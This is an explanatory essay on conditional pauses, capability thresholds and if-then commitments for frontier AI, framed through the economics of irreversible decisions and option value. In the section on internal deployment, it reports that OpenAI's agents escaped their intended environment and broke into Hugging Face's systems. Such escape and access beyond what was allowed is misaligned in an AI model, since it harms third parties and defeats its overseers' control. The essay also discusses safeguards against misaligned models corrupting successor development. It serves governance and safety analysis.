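# Conditional pauses and staged scaling of frontier AI as rules for irreversible decisions

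## Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and replace them with stronger ones every few months. Some effects of a stronger model may be impossible to undo, so developers can set rules in advance for when to go ahead with the next model, when to wait and when to refuse. Under *staged scaling*, a developer increases a model's size or ability in steps and runs tests between them. A *conditional pause* is a halt that starts when a test gives a specified result and ends once a specified condition holds. The question of when to make an irreversible choice is much older than AI, and economists have had a precise way to think about it since the 1970s.

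A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models existing at a given time. "General" means that the model can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text or code, which is roughly what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) means by "general-purpose". Developers produce the model by *training* it, using software that feeds it huge quantities of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, its *weights*, until its outputs improve. This takes a great deal of *compute*, the processing power that developers use to train, study or run AI models. Developers then refine the model in *post-training*. *Evaluating* a model means testing what it can do and how it behaves. *Deploying* it means putting it to use inside the company, in a product for customers, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A developer can stop between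 any of these stages. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Evidence about the dangers of frontier AI tends to arrive late. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Here, "waiting" means letting AI development continue. In the economics of irreversible decisions, it instead means holding back a step that nobody can undo, such as releasing a stronger model's weights.

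### A wilderness and a ring road

The economic argument began with decisions about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop or preserve a wild area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned highway around Paris that threatened public forests. The usual way to judge such projects was to replace each uncertain benefit with its expected value, the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes, and then choose the land use that scored higher. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that using this method leads to approving irreversible projects too often when better information will arrive later.

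The proof is short. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set it out with two periods, now and later. Whoever develops the land now has developed it for good. Whoever preserves it now can choose again later. The later benefits of each use are uncertain, and everything turns on whether the uncertainty clears up before the second choice. If it does not, the best the owner can do later is to pick the use with the higher average, so the later part of the value of preserving now is

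max(E[preserve], E[develop]),

where E stands for expected value. If the truth comes out in time, the owner can pick the better use in each case, and the later part becomes

E[max(preserve, develop)].

Choosing after receiving new information gives an expected value at least as high as choosing beforehand (a consequence of Jensen's inequality). The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of preserving the land or leaves it unchanged. It adds nothing to the value of developing now, because an owner who has already developed the land cannot act on the new information. Immediate development thus needs a stronger case than it would without the prospect of learning.

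Fisher and Hanemann used a partly hypothetical case, a wild relative of corn from a remote mountain range in Mexico, to show how much the prospect of learning can raise the threshold for irreversible development. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the plant's habitat would bring any benefit, in the form of a new crop. They put the expected future benefit of development at $3.111 billion and that of preservation at $0.763 billion. Even so, the chance to learn first was worth $0.328 billion. Immediate development was justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas an analyst who ignored the prospect of learning would have approved it for any excess.

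None of this requires a dislike of risk. Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that a person in an inflexible position cannot respond to news, and so loses whatever the news is worth. The prospect of better research on tropical forests is a reason to conserve more of them today, even though the research may find that they are worth less than people now believe. People seem to reason this way in practice. In a laboratory experiment, Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for the prediction that subjects who expect more information take a less irreversible position.

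The proof depends on an all-or-nothing choice, and the effect is less certain for projects that can be of any size. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

The result still allows irreversible projects whose benefits are large enough. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote this passage against a critic and describe the correction as a shadow tax on development.

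### Waiting as an option

Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck described the problem in terms of financial options in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. A firm that could build a factory is in a similar position. *Exercising* the option means taking the step, which ends the possibility of waiting. *Deferral* means keeping the option for another period.

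In Dixit and Pindyck's best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected net value of $600, which looks like a good investment. But a firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up can expect $773, even though it gives up the first year's sale. The possibility of waiting is therefore worth $173. A firm that builds today loses that value, and they counted the loss as part of the cost of the investment.

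Bernanke (1980) argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that an investor should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. When news arrives continuously, the same logic gives a trigger level at which to invest.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is considering one step to a stronger model. With probability 0.9, the step is safe and worth 100. Otherwise, it causes a loss of 500. A payoff one period later is worth 0.95 times the same payoff today.

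Acting now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Because this is positive, the usual rule is to go ahead.

If the developer waits one period and learns whether the step is safe, it takes the step only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 = 85.5. If it waits and learns nothing, it faces the same gamble a period later, worth 0.95 × 40 = 38.

These figures give two different option values:

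- The *quasi-option value*, the concept of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the gain from information that arrives while the developer holds off. It is 85.5 − 38 = 47.5.
- The *real option value*, the concept of Dixit and Pindyck, is the expected value of the decision when waiting is allowed, minus its value if the developer has to settle the matter now. It is 85.5 − 40 = 45.5.

The quasi-option value here is the expected damage that the developer avoids by waiting, discounted by one period: 0.95 × 0.1 × 500 = 47.5. The real option value is smaller by 2, because delaying a gamble worth 40 by one period loses 5 percent of its value. Bernanke's rule compares the same two quantities, the loss of 2 from deferring and the value of 47.5 from the information.

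Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the quasi-option value and the real option value were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found the flaw in Fisher's proof and split the real option value into the quasi-option value plus the value of pure postponement, which is −2 in this example. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, worked out the general relation. In Traeger's wording, the quasi-option value is the value of learning given that one postpones, and the real option value is the net value of postponing given that one will learn.

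The difference matters because only the real option value is enough by itself to decide whether to wait. If it is positive, the developer should wait. The quasi-option value can be positive even when the developer should act at once, so a developer who uses it has to add the value of taking the step later without learning anything (38 in the example) and compare the total, 85.5, with the 40 from acting now. The table repeats the calculation for a riskier step and a much safer one.

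| Chance that the step is safe | Act now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value | Real option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −20 | 76 | 0 | 76 | 76 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 40 | 85.5 | 38 | 47.5 | 45.5 | Wait |
| 0.998 | 98.8 | 94.81 | 93.86 | 0.95 | 0 | Act now |

At a chance of 0.8, a developer who had to make a final decision now would abandon the step, so both option values are measured from zero and are equal. At 0.998, learning more is still worth 0.95, but waiting one period loses almost 5.

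The example also shows how much the option to wait can lower the risk at which a developer should go ahead immediately. Under the usual rule, the developer goes ahead whenever the chance of disaster is below one in six. If it can wait and learn the truth, it should go ahead immediately only if that chance is just under 1 percent or lower. For risks between those two figures, a developer following the usual rule would go ahead when it should wait.

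Greater uncertainty also favors waiting. If the safe outcome gains 200 and the disaster loses 1,400, acting now is still worth 40, but waiting to learn is worth 171, twice as much as before. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, proves this more generally for firms deciding when to adopt AI. Spreading out the possible outcomes around the same average can raise the value of waiting without changing the value of immediate deployment.

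There is little evidence on how large the option value is outside textbook examples. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, cites a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified more conservation there, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. (The chapter's formula for quasi-option value matches what Traeger and most of the finance literature would call real option value, so figures with the same label may not measure the same thing.) The values in the worked example are large because the rare loss is five times the size of the likely gain and because waiting removes all uncertainty. Real tests are less valuable because they leave some uncertainty.

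### What the result needs

The step has to be irreversible, or nearly so. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way, and distinguishes two more useful meanings, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique. Option value concerns flexibility, which comes in degrees. Suppose the developer could repair the damage from a bad step easily enough that the total loss was 50 instead of 500. Acting now would then be worth 85, and waiting 85.5. Almost all of the advantage of waiting in the example therefore comes from the damage being hard to undo.

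The developer must also be able to delay the step and willing to change its mind. Tewari repeats a warning from research on business strategy that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision still to make. A company that runs tests between steps but would proceed whatever the results gets no option value from them. In the example, waiting is worth 38 to such a company, and it would have done better to act at once.

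Waiting has option value only if information arrives during the delay. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the ignorance. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on an effective altruism forum, responds to loose uses of the concept by arguing that delay can beat acting now only if decision-makers expect to decide with better information later or expect the action itself to become more beneficial.

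The problem is harder when the irreversible step itself produces the information. Arrow and Fisher assumed that knowledge grows whether or not anyone develops the land. Critics replied that sometimes one learns only by developing, as when drilling is the only way to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Fisher and Hanemann conceded in their 1985 paper that this strengthens the case for some development. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, uses the release of genetically modified organisms to show that the extra caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces information. Fisher and Hanemann thought such cases were less common than the critics supposed, since researchers can, for example, study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing its habitat. They also asked how much development is needed to learn, since a few exploratory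 wells may be enough.

Frontier AI developers can learn some things while holding back and others only by going ahead. Evaluating a finished model without releasing it is like studying the plant. Learning about a model that has not yet been trained is closer to drilling, because the developer cannot test it, though it can study smaller models. Small steps are appealing in this second case if what a developer learns from them carries over to large ones. Tewari derives a comparable condition for a business that can run a limited pilot before committing itself. The pilot is better than simply waiting exactly when the expected value of the capability it builds exceeds its cost.

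Finally, the delay must not itself close the option. If the opportunity in the worked example had a 53 percent chance of vanishing during the wait, leaving nothing, waiting would be worth about 40, no more than acting now. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where some people argue for delay because the science is advancing fast. Acting now could sink money into controls that may prove unnecessary, while delay lets the planet warm irreversibly. When both acting and waiting have irreversible effects, the argument for keeping options open does not by itself favour either.

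## What a developer commits to when it scales up a model

The worked example treated the move to a stronger model as a single step, but a real developer can take at least five, often months apart. It can train the model, use it inside the company, offer it to customers through an interface, publish its weights, and let it do research on its successor. Taking one step does not commit the developer to the others. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it had trained but did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic judged the model's cybersecurity abilities too advanced for broad release. It kept the option of a broad release but gave access only to selected technology partners, so that they could prepare their defences before less careful developers had similar models.

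### Five acts and their options

The owner of the wild land had an *option to defer*. *Real Options*, a primer on the subject, describes another kind, the *option to abandon* a project partway, which a firm gains when it pays for the project in a series of outlays, known as *staged investment*.

A developer can defer a training run before it starts. The run itself is a staged investment, because the developer uses compute week by week and can stop partway through. When the run finishes, the developer has weights that it can test, use, release, shelve or delete. Training therefore uses up the option to defer and creates these later options.

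A developer that uses a new model only for its own work can stop at any time, but harm can happen before it does. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. The model was internal, so a rule that covered only public releases would not have applied to it.

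When customers send requests to a model through an interface, the model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can widen access in stages or withdraw it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access. A developer that publishes a model's weights, however, cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

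Letting a model do research on its successor affects the developer's later options. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate risk. If AI research speeds up but a month-long safety test still takes a month, pausing for the test gives up more progress than before and yields no more information. The models may, however, speed up the testing too.

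| Act | Options before the act | Options left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training a larger model | Defer the run, or stop it partway | Test, use, release, shelve or delete the weights |
| Using it inside the company | Defer, or start with a few tasks | Stop using it |
| Offering it through an interface | Defer, or widen access in stages | Restrict or withdraw access |
| Publishing its weights | Defer | None over copies already downloaded |
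| Letting it research its successor | Defer, or hand over tasks in stages | Stop the work, and decide whether to train the successor |

How far a developer can undo the effects of each act is a separate matter from whether it can stop.

The comparison with finance also needs adjusting because the holder of a financial option pays the exercise price. For a developer taking one of these steps, the equivalent of that price includes expected harm, much of which may fall on people outside the company. Suppose the developer in the worked example kept the whole gain but bore only a tenth of the loss. Its incentives would be the same as if the damage were ten times smaller, so it would have almost no reason to wait, even though waiting would still be much better for everyone taken together.

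### Why a threshold works in reverse

In investment theory, a firm waits until a project's value passes a trigger and then acts, whereas under a capability threshold, a developer continues until its model's score passes the threshold and then stops. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model "fails" by doing well at something dangerous.

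The difference is that a firm uses the price of widgets to estimate what it would gain from building the factory, while a developer uses dangerous-capability test scores more to estimate the harm the next step could cause. Greater potential harm is a reason to wait, just as a higher building cost is in ordinary investment theory.

The rule for going ahead looks more familiar. Let c stand for a model's capability, R(c) for the protection that a model of that capability needs, and P for the protection that the developer has in place. The developer may go ahead when

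P − R(c) ≥ 0.

A more dangerous model shrinks the difference by raising R(c), and better safeguards widen it by raising P. The developer acts when the difference rises to a trigger, much as an investor in a factory does. The investor only has to watch the price of widgets, but the developer has to do the work that raises P or find out that R(c) is lower than it feared. If nobody does either during a pause, the condition for ending the pause will never be met.

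While R(c) is uncertain and tests are improving, option theory also gives a developer a reason to want more protection than its best estimate of the minimum. In the worked example, being able to wait and learn similarly lowered the acceptable chance of disaster from one in six to about 1 percent.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "red-lighting" for stopping development and "green-lighting" for approving the next stage once it is safe enough. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, wants both to apply at every new level of capability, and warns against imagining one long pause after which the race resumes as before. If a system had no way to green-light anything, deferring development would amount to abandoning it. Carlsmith also thinks the right standard could change if unapproved projects were catching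 up, in which case R would depend on rivals as well as on the model.

### A model of the release ladder

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies option theory directly to the timing of AI releases. It aims to explain a familiar pattern in which a company is quiet for a while, issues a burst of small updates, goes quiet again and then releases something much bigger.

Buhai assumes one firm whose technical standing and reputation form a "state" that drifts at random and that only the firm can see. The firm can reset this state in two ways. A *patch*, such as a fine-tune or a price change, is cheap and easy to reverse. A *pivot*, such as a new base model, costs more and is harder to reverse. The firm also controls a publication clock, which sets how often it publishes performance and safety results. Outsiders can see whether the clock is running. A buyer adopts the product once the public estimate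 of the state is high enough.

The solution is a ladder with two rungs. The firm does nothing while the state stays between a lower trigger, β₁, and an upper trigger, β₂. If the state falls to β₁, the firm patches, and if it rises to β₂, the firm pivots. Each reset moves the state to its own target, z₁* or z₂*. At each trigger,

V(βᵢ) = V(zᵢ*) − Kᵢ,

where V is the value of the firm and Kᵢ is the cost of the reset. The firm acts exactly when carrying on is worth no more than paying for the reset. In the standard examples, higher costs push the triggers further apart, so the firm waits longer and then makes a larger jump. If the firm also announces short silences around the triggers, the model rules out equilibria in which it dithers there, acting or waiting at random.

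Debt distorts only the less reversible decisions. Buhai shows that the value lost through debt is at most the expected, discounted cost to a new owner of making the harder reset after a default. If a new owner could make the same patches for free, debt does not change when the firm makes them, though it can still change when the firm pivots.

Buhai's model is a useful account of how a profit-seeking company might time its releases, though Buhai proposes statistical tests without running them. It leaves out most of what matters for decisions about dangerous steps. The model defines welfare as the value to the firm plus the value to the buyer, which excludes harm to anyone else. "Reversible" means that a new owner could cheaply redo the engineering. The firm has no rivals, and no mistake is final because it can pivot repeatedly.

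Buhai proposes letting firms announce quiet periods around major releases, with limits on their length and frequency. This proposal looks worse once outsiders can get hurt, because they would receive the least news about safety when they most needed it. Buhai's other main proposal, to certify that a firm can roll back a release quickly, would hold up better in that case.

### Delay can do lasting damage too

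As in climate policy, holding back on AI can also do lasting harm. Carlsmith points out that during a delay, people die whom safe, highly advanced AI might have saved, and civilisation remains exposed to other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Carlsmith puts rough numbers on this. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is perhaps 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would remove both dangers, another year of delay pays for itself if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to the survival of civilisation and the higher one to the lifespans of people alive today. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a well-run delay to pass this test easily. (Nick Bostrom, counting only people now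 alive, also finds that at most a few years of delay are usually worthwhile.)

This calculation depends on how fast the risk falls. A year's delay is worthwhile if the work done in that time would cut the risk from 20 percent to 19, but not if it would cut it only to 19.95 percent, even though the remaining risk would be appalling. Carlsmith therefore objects to demands for formal proof of safety before a pause can end.

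During a pause, researchers can make the next step safer as well as learn about it. The calculation includes this benefit, but quasi-option value leaves it out. Suppose that waiting one period in the worked example raised the chance of safety from 0.9 to 0.95 but gave no information about whether this particular step was safe. Waiting would be worth 0.95 × (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500) = 66.5, against 40 for acting now, so safety work alone can make a pause worthwhile.

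Some of the possible losses from delay are political. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing a pause across countries could concentrate power, for instance in a single international AI project or in one country with overwhelming military strength. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian states, which might use AI to entrench themselves permanently.

### The case for waiting to regulate

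The same theory can support leaving AI companies alone. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argued that regulators have a real option too, since they can act now or wait to use their authority until they know more. Legislators who write rules too early may fix the wrong problem, and Rinehart thought existing law would cover much of the gap in the meantime, pointing to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

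The argument is right that a premature law can be hard to remove and that legislators learn by waiting. But nobody can recall published weights the way a legislature can repeal a bad law. Developers also keep exercising their own options while regulators wait. On existential risks, Rinehart answers that detection is more important than prevention. That works only if people can detect the danger before the damage is permanent and can then act on it.

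Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept part of the case for waiting. They want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term but to start building the ability to regulate now, since this will take years. Their list includes reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and the capacity to test models before deployment. They say these measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies. This seems optimistic for mandatory testing, which is also on their list, but more plausible for the rest. Rinehart assumes governments already have the option to regulate later, which Winter and Bullock think they need to invest in creating.

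### Building the ability to pause

Pausing raises the same problem, because a company can halt its own work, as OpenAI did in part, but cannot make its rivals wait. The owner of the wild land can wait because nobody else can develop it.

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

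The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that 1,224 employees had signed the letter by the next day and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Simon Willison, a programmer and AI blogger, put the number at 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One early count that Mowshowitz quotes found that only 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed.

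The letter asked for an option, which made it easier for people who disagreed about using it to sign together. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the letter far too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or over 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. Even 2 percent is above the limit of about 1 percent in the worked example, but that limit depends on invented payoffs and on the assumption that waiting would settle the question.

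Some people soon wanted more than preparation. By September, according to Axios, Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". State legislators called on the labs that month to immediately negotiate a pacing framework that independent parties could verify, in a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

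Carlsmith's essay identifies computing power as the easiest thing to control during a pause, because a few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Better algorithms are much harder to police. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Carlsmith therefore thinks governments could sustain a pause for a few years, but doubts they could do so for decades.

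Approving the next step may be harder. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's safety case (its detailed argument that a step is safe) and keep the contents secret. An international body with American and Chinese staff would have trouble persuading either government that it could protect that government's secrets. It would also need enough power to restrain both countries, and governments might struggle to take that power back. Carlsmith suggests dividing the power among several independent bodies and giving it an expiry date.

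## Capability thresholds and if-then commitments as decision rules

To apply the rule P − R(c) ≥ 0, a developer has to decide how much protection, R(c), a model with capability c needs. It can decide this before the model exists, when the answer would not yet delay a product. An *if-then commitment* is a promise, made in advance, that if a model can do X, the developer will have protections Y in place or will delay development or deployment. X is a *capability threshold*, and the test result that counts as crossing it is the *trigger*.

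METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked out the idea in 2023. Its policy director, Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes the question that METR put to companies: which abilities, if your models turned out to have them, would you be unprepared to handle safely today? METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a company's policy for such abilities should cover. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR with the idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

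If-then commitments appealed to people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous. Those who expected danger soon could expect protections soon, and those who thought it remote could expect the commitments to require little beyond testing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that legislators in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these policies in their frontier AI laws.

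### One tripwire in six parts

Karnofsky calls capability thresholds "tripwires". His main example concerns advice on making weapons.

Choosing a capability threshold starts with identifying a threat. For example, few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and fewer still want to, but a model as helpful as an expert adviser would let many more people try. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) thinks the damage could plausibly reach trillions of dollars. Because strong protections are expensive, he looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion. He also wanted threats whose damage would remain high even after society had responded to early incidents. AI-assisted fraud may fail this test, since banks could improve their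 defences before losses grew too large.

The *capability threshold* describes what the model would have to be able to do. In his primer, Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing such a weapon. Companies define their thresholds less exactly. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the comparable threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

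Nobody can run the experiment that would show for certain whether a model has crossed the threshold, so developers have to rely on *evaluations*. Evaluators can ask volunteers to complete safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help or, more cheaply, quiz the model on biology. An easy test is informative mainly when the model fails, because a good adviser would probably get basic questions right, but a poor one might too. For models that pass the easy tests, Karnofsky proposes *limit evals*, the hardest tests that are practical to run. If a model passes those, the developer should assume that it may well have crossed the threshold.

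Evaluators are having trouble making tests hard enough. Painter describes research tasks that METR designed to take experts eight hours. Models already did about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests kept changing. It now argues from all the evidence it has. This probably makes its judgements more accurate, but it weakens the commitment, because the company no longer says beforehand which result would count as crossing the threshold.

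Karnofsky's example requires two *protections*. Determined users must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the weights. One is of little use without the other, because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A *red team* (a group that tries to break the safeguards) can test whether users would fail to get the advice. Anthropic's current protections include automatic filters, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security controls on the weights.

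If the protections are missing, the developer must halt. Karnofsky would not let it deploy or even store the model, so it would probably have to pause development once tests suggested that the model was nearing the threshold. METR made the halt depend on which protection is missing. A developer that cannot prevent misuse should not deploy the model, even internally, and one that cannot secure the weights should stop developing further models with the same ability. Anthropic, which dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, now promises to maintain or improve its existing protections at this threshold.

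The *condition for resuming* is that the missing protections are in place, so the length of the pause depends on how hard they are to build. METR accepted that for some abilities a pause might have to last indefinitely, until researchers made major advances in the science of AI safety. Both METR and Karnofsky allowed an escape clause for developers facing less careful rivals. A developer using METR's version must tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe.

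### Capability, compute or estimated risk

Instead of capability, a rule could base its threshold on the size of a training run, which is a rough proxy for the model's capability, c. It could also use the developer's estimate of the risk that remains after its protections, which amounts to estimating whether P is large enough for R(c).

A developer knows how much compute it plans to use, so a compute threshold can stop a training run before it begins. But the link between compute and danger keeps changing. In Carlsmith's example, the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a limit set today would in two years allow models that would take eight times as much compute to train now. It would also miss improvements from post-training and better tools. Compute is more useful for deciding when to test. Anthropic's original policy called for new evaluations after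 every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which adjusts for better algorithms, and OpenAI's 2023 framework called for them after every twofold increase.

Capability thresholds apply to a dangerous ability however the model acquired it. METR deliberately counted fine-tuning, prompting and tools as "scaling". But a developer needs a model to test, so it may have already trained a dangerous one by the time it learns of the danger. How dangerous an ability is also depends on conditions outside the model. Karnofsky points out that strict controls on DNA synthesis might make a biological weapon infeasible even with expert advice.

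A threshold on estimated risk can take account of such defences and the developer's own. The sixteen companies that made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 promised to define when severe risks would be "intolerable". But these risks are hard to estimate. In the worked example, a developer should go ahead at a 0.5 percent chance of disaster and wait at 2 percent, but there are no past AI catastrophes to show which figure is right. The estimate also usually comes from the company that wants to proceed.

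These measures have different enough faults that they work better together. Compute can determine when to test, and capability can determine the protections. Rough risk estimates can help decide which capabilities belong on the list, which is how Karnofsky used his damage figures.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The last of Karnofsky's six tripwires is AI that can do the work of a top company's research teams at similar cost, or otherwise dramatically accelerate AI progress. This tripwire affects all the others because, as Painter explains, if models can improve themselves, a developer can no longer say with confidence what they are unable to do.

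*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note for the research organisation Forethought, sets the danger threshold at AI that makes a company's *software progress* three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. Software progress covers better algorithms, data, prompts and tools, but not extra chips. A company that used to halve the compute it needed for training every 12 months would now halve it every 4, an eightfold improvement in a year. Davidson thinks this would probably require AI to automate more than 75 percent of research tasks, and that progress might soon speed up further.

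A company should therefore act on either of two earlier warning signs. The first is a doubling in the pace of software progress, plausibly because of AI, so that three years' worth happens in 18 months. The period is long so that a brief lucky streak does not trigger a response. The second is that models can do many research tasks on their own. A company might choose ten tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them could not speed up research much. This second test guards against progress accelerating so suddenly that the company has little time between a doubling and a tripling.

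If the company sees either sign, it should pause unless it already has strong protections. The main protections Davidson proposes are security that can withstand a well-resourced state, safeguards that stop a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) from corrupting the development of its successors, and an outside body that must approve high-stakes decisions.

Anthropic's current threshold requires only a doubling of progress, but it can be as high as Davidson's danger level because it counts progress in overall capabilities, including the part that comes from more compute. In Anthropic's own illustration, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, a ninefold gain in all, and doubled progress means an 81-fold gain. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of software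 progress in one. That is Davidson's danger level, well past the warning sign. Anthropic can, however, declare the threshold met because it expects the acceleration, without waiting to observe it.

It did this in November 2026. In February, Anthropic had said that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective. METR then studied the company's internal data and, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the increase. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold already. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's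 Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed their early warning threshold.

Five days after METR's findings came out, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The day before the announcement, the company had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. An estimate of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether progress has doubled, and outsiders will struggle to produce a better one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

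### Shah's case for a later pause

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended conditional pauses against two alternatives. He proposed regulations that would make developers stop when fairly standard tests showed that a model was too risky, with some room for error. Developers could continue only after giving sufficient evidence that the harm would not occur.

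One alternative was to deploy new models, watch for harms and repair them. Shah thought this much better than racing ahead, since people can fix many problems while they are still small. But it gives no reason to stop when a model looks like it could be very dangerous. Shah accepted that a pause might help less cautious rivals and lead to faster progress afterwards, but thought that failing to stop in such a case would be worse. The argument depends on some harms being too large or permanent to repair, as in the economics of irreversible decisions.

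The other alternative was an immediate ban on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Shah's case against it has five premises:

1. Safety researchers can do more with powerful models, and a later pause gives them more powerful models to study.
2. As evidence of danger becomes clearer, people will be willing to sustain a longer pause. (Shah was very uncertain about this.)
3. In the meantime, real-world use teaches people how to handle misuse and wider social harms.
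4. A rule against building very dangerous systems will attract more support than a blanket ban, and it does not require anyone to give up what they are already doing.
5. A trigger can be cautious enough to make the chance of pausing too late tiny.

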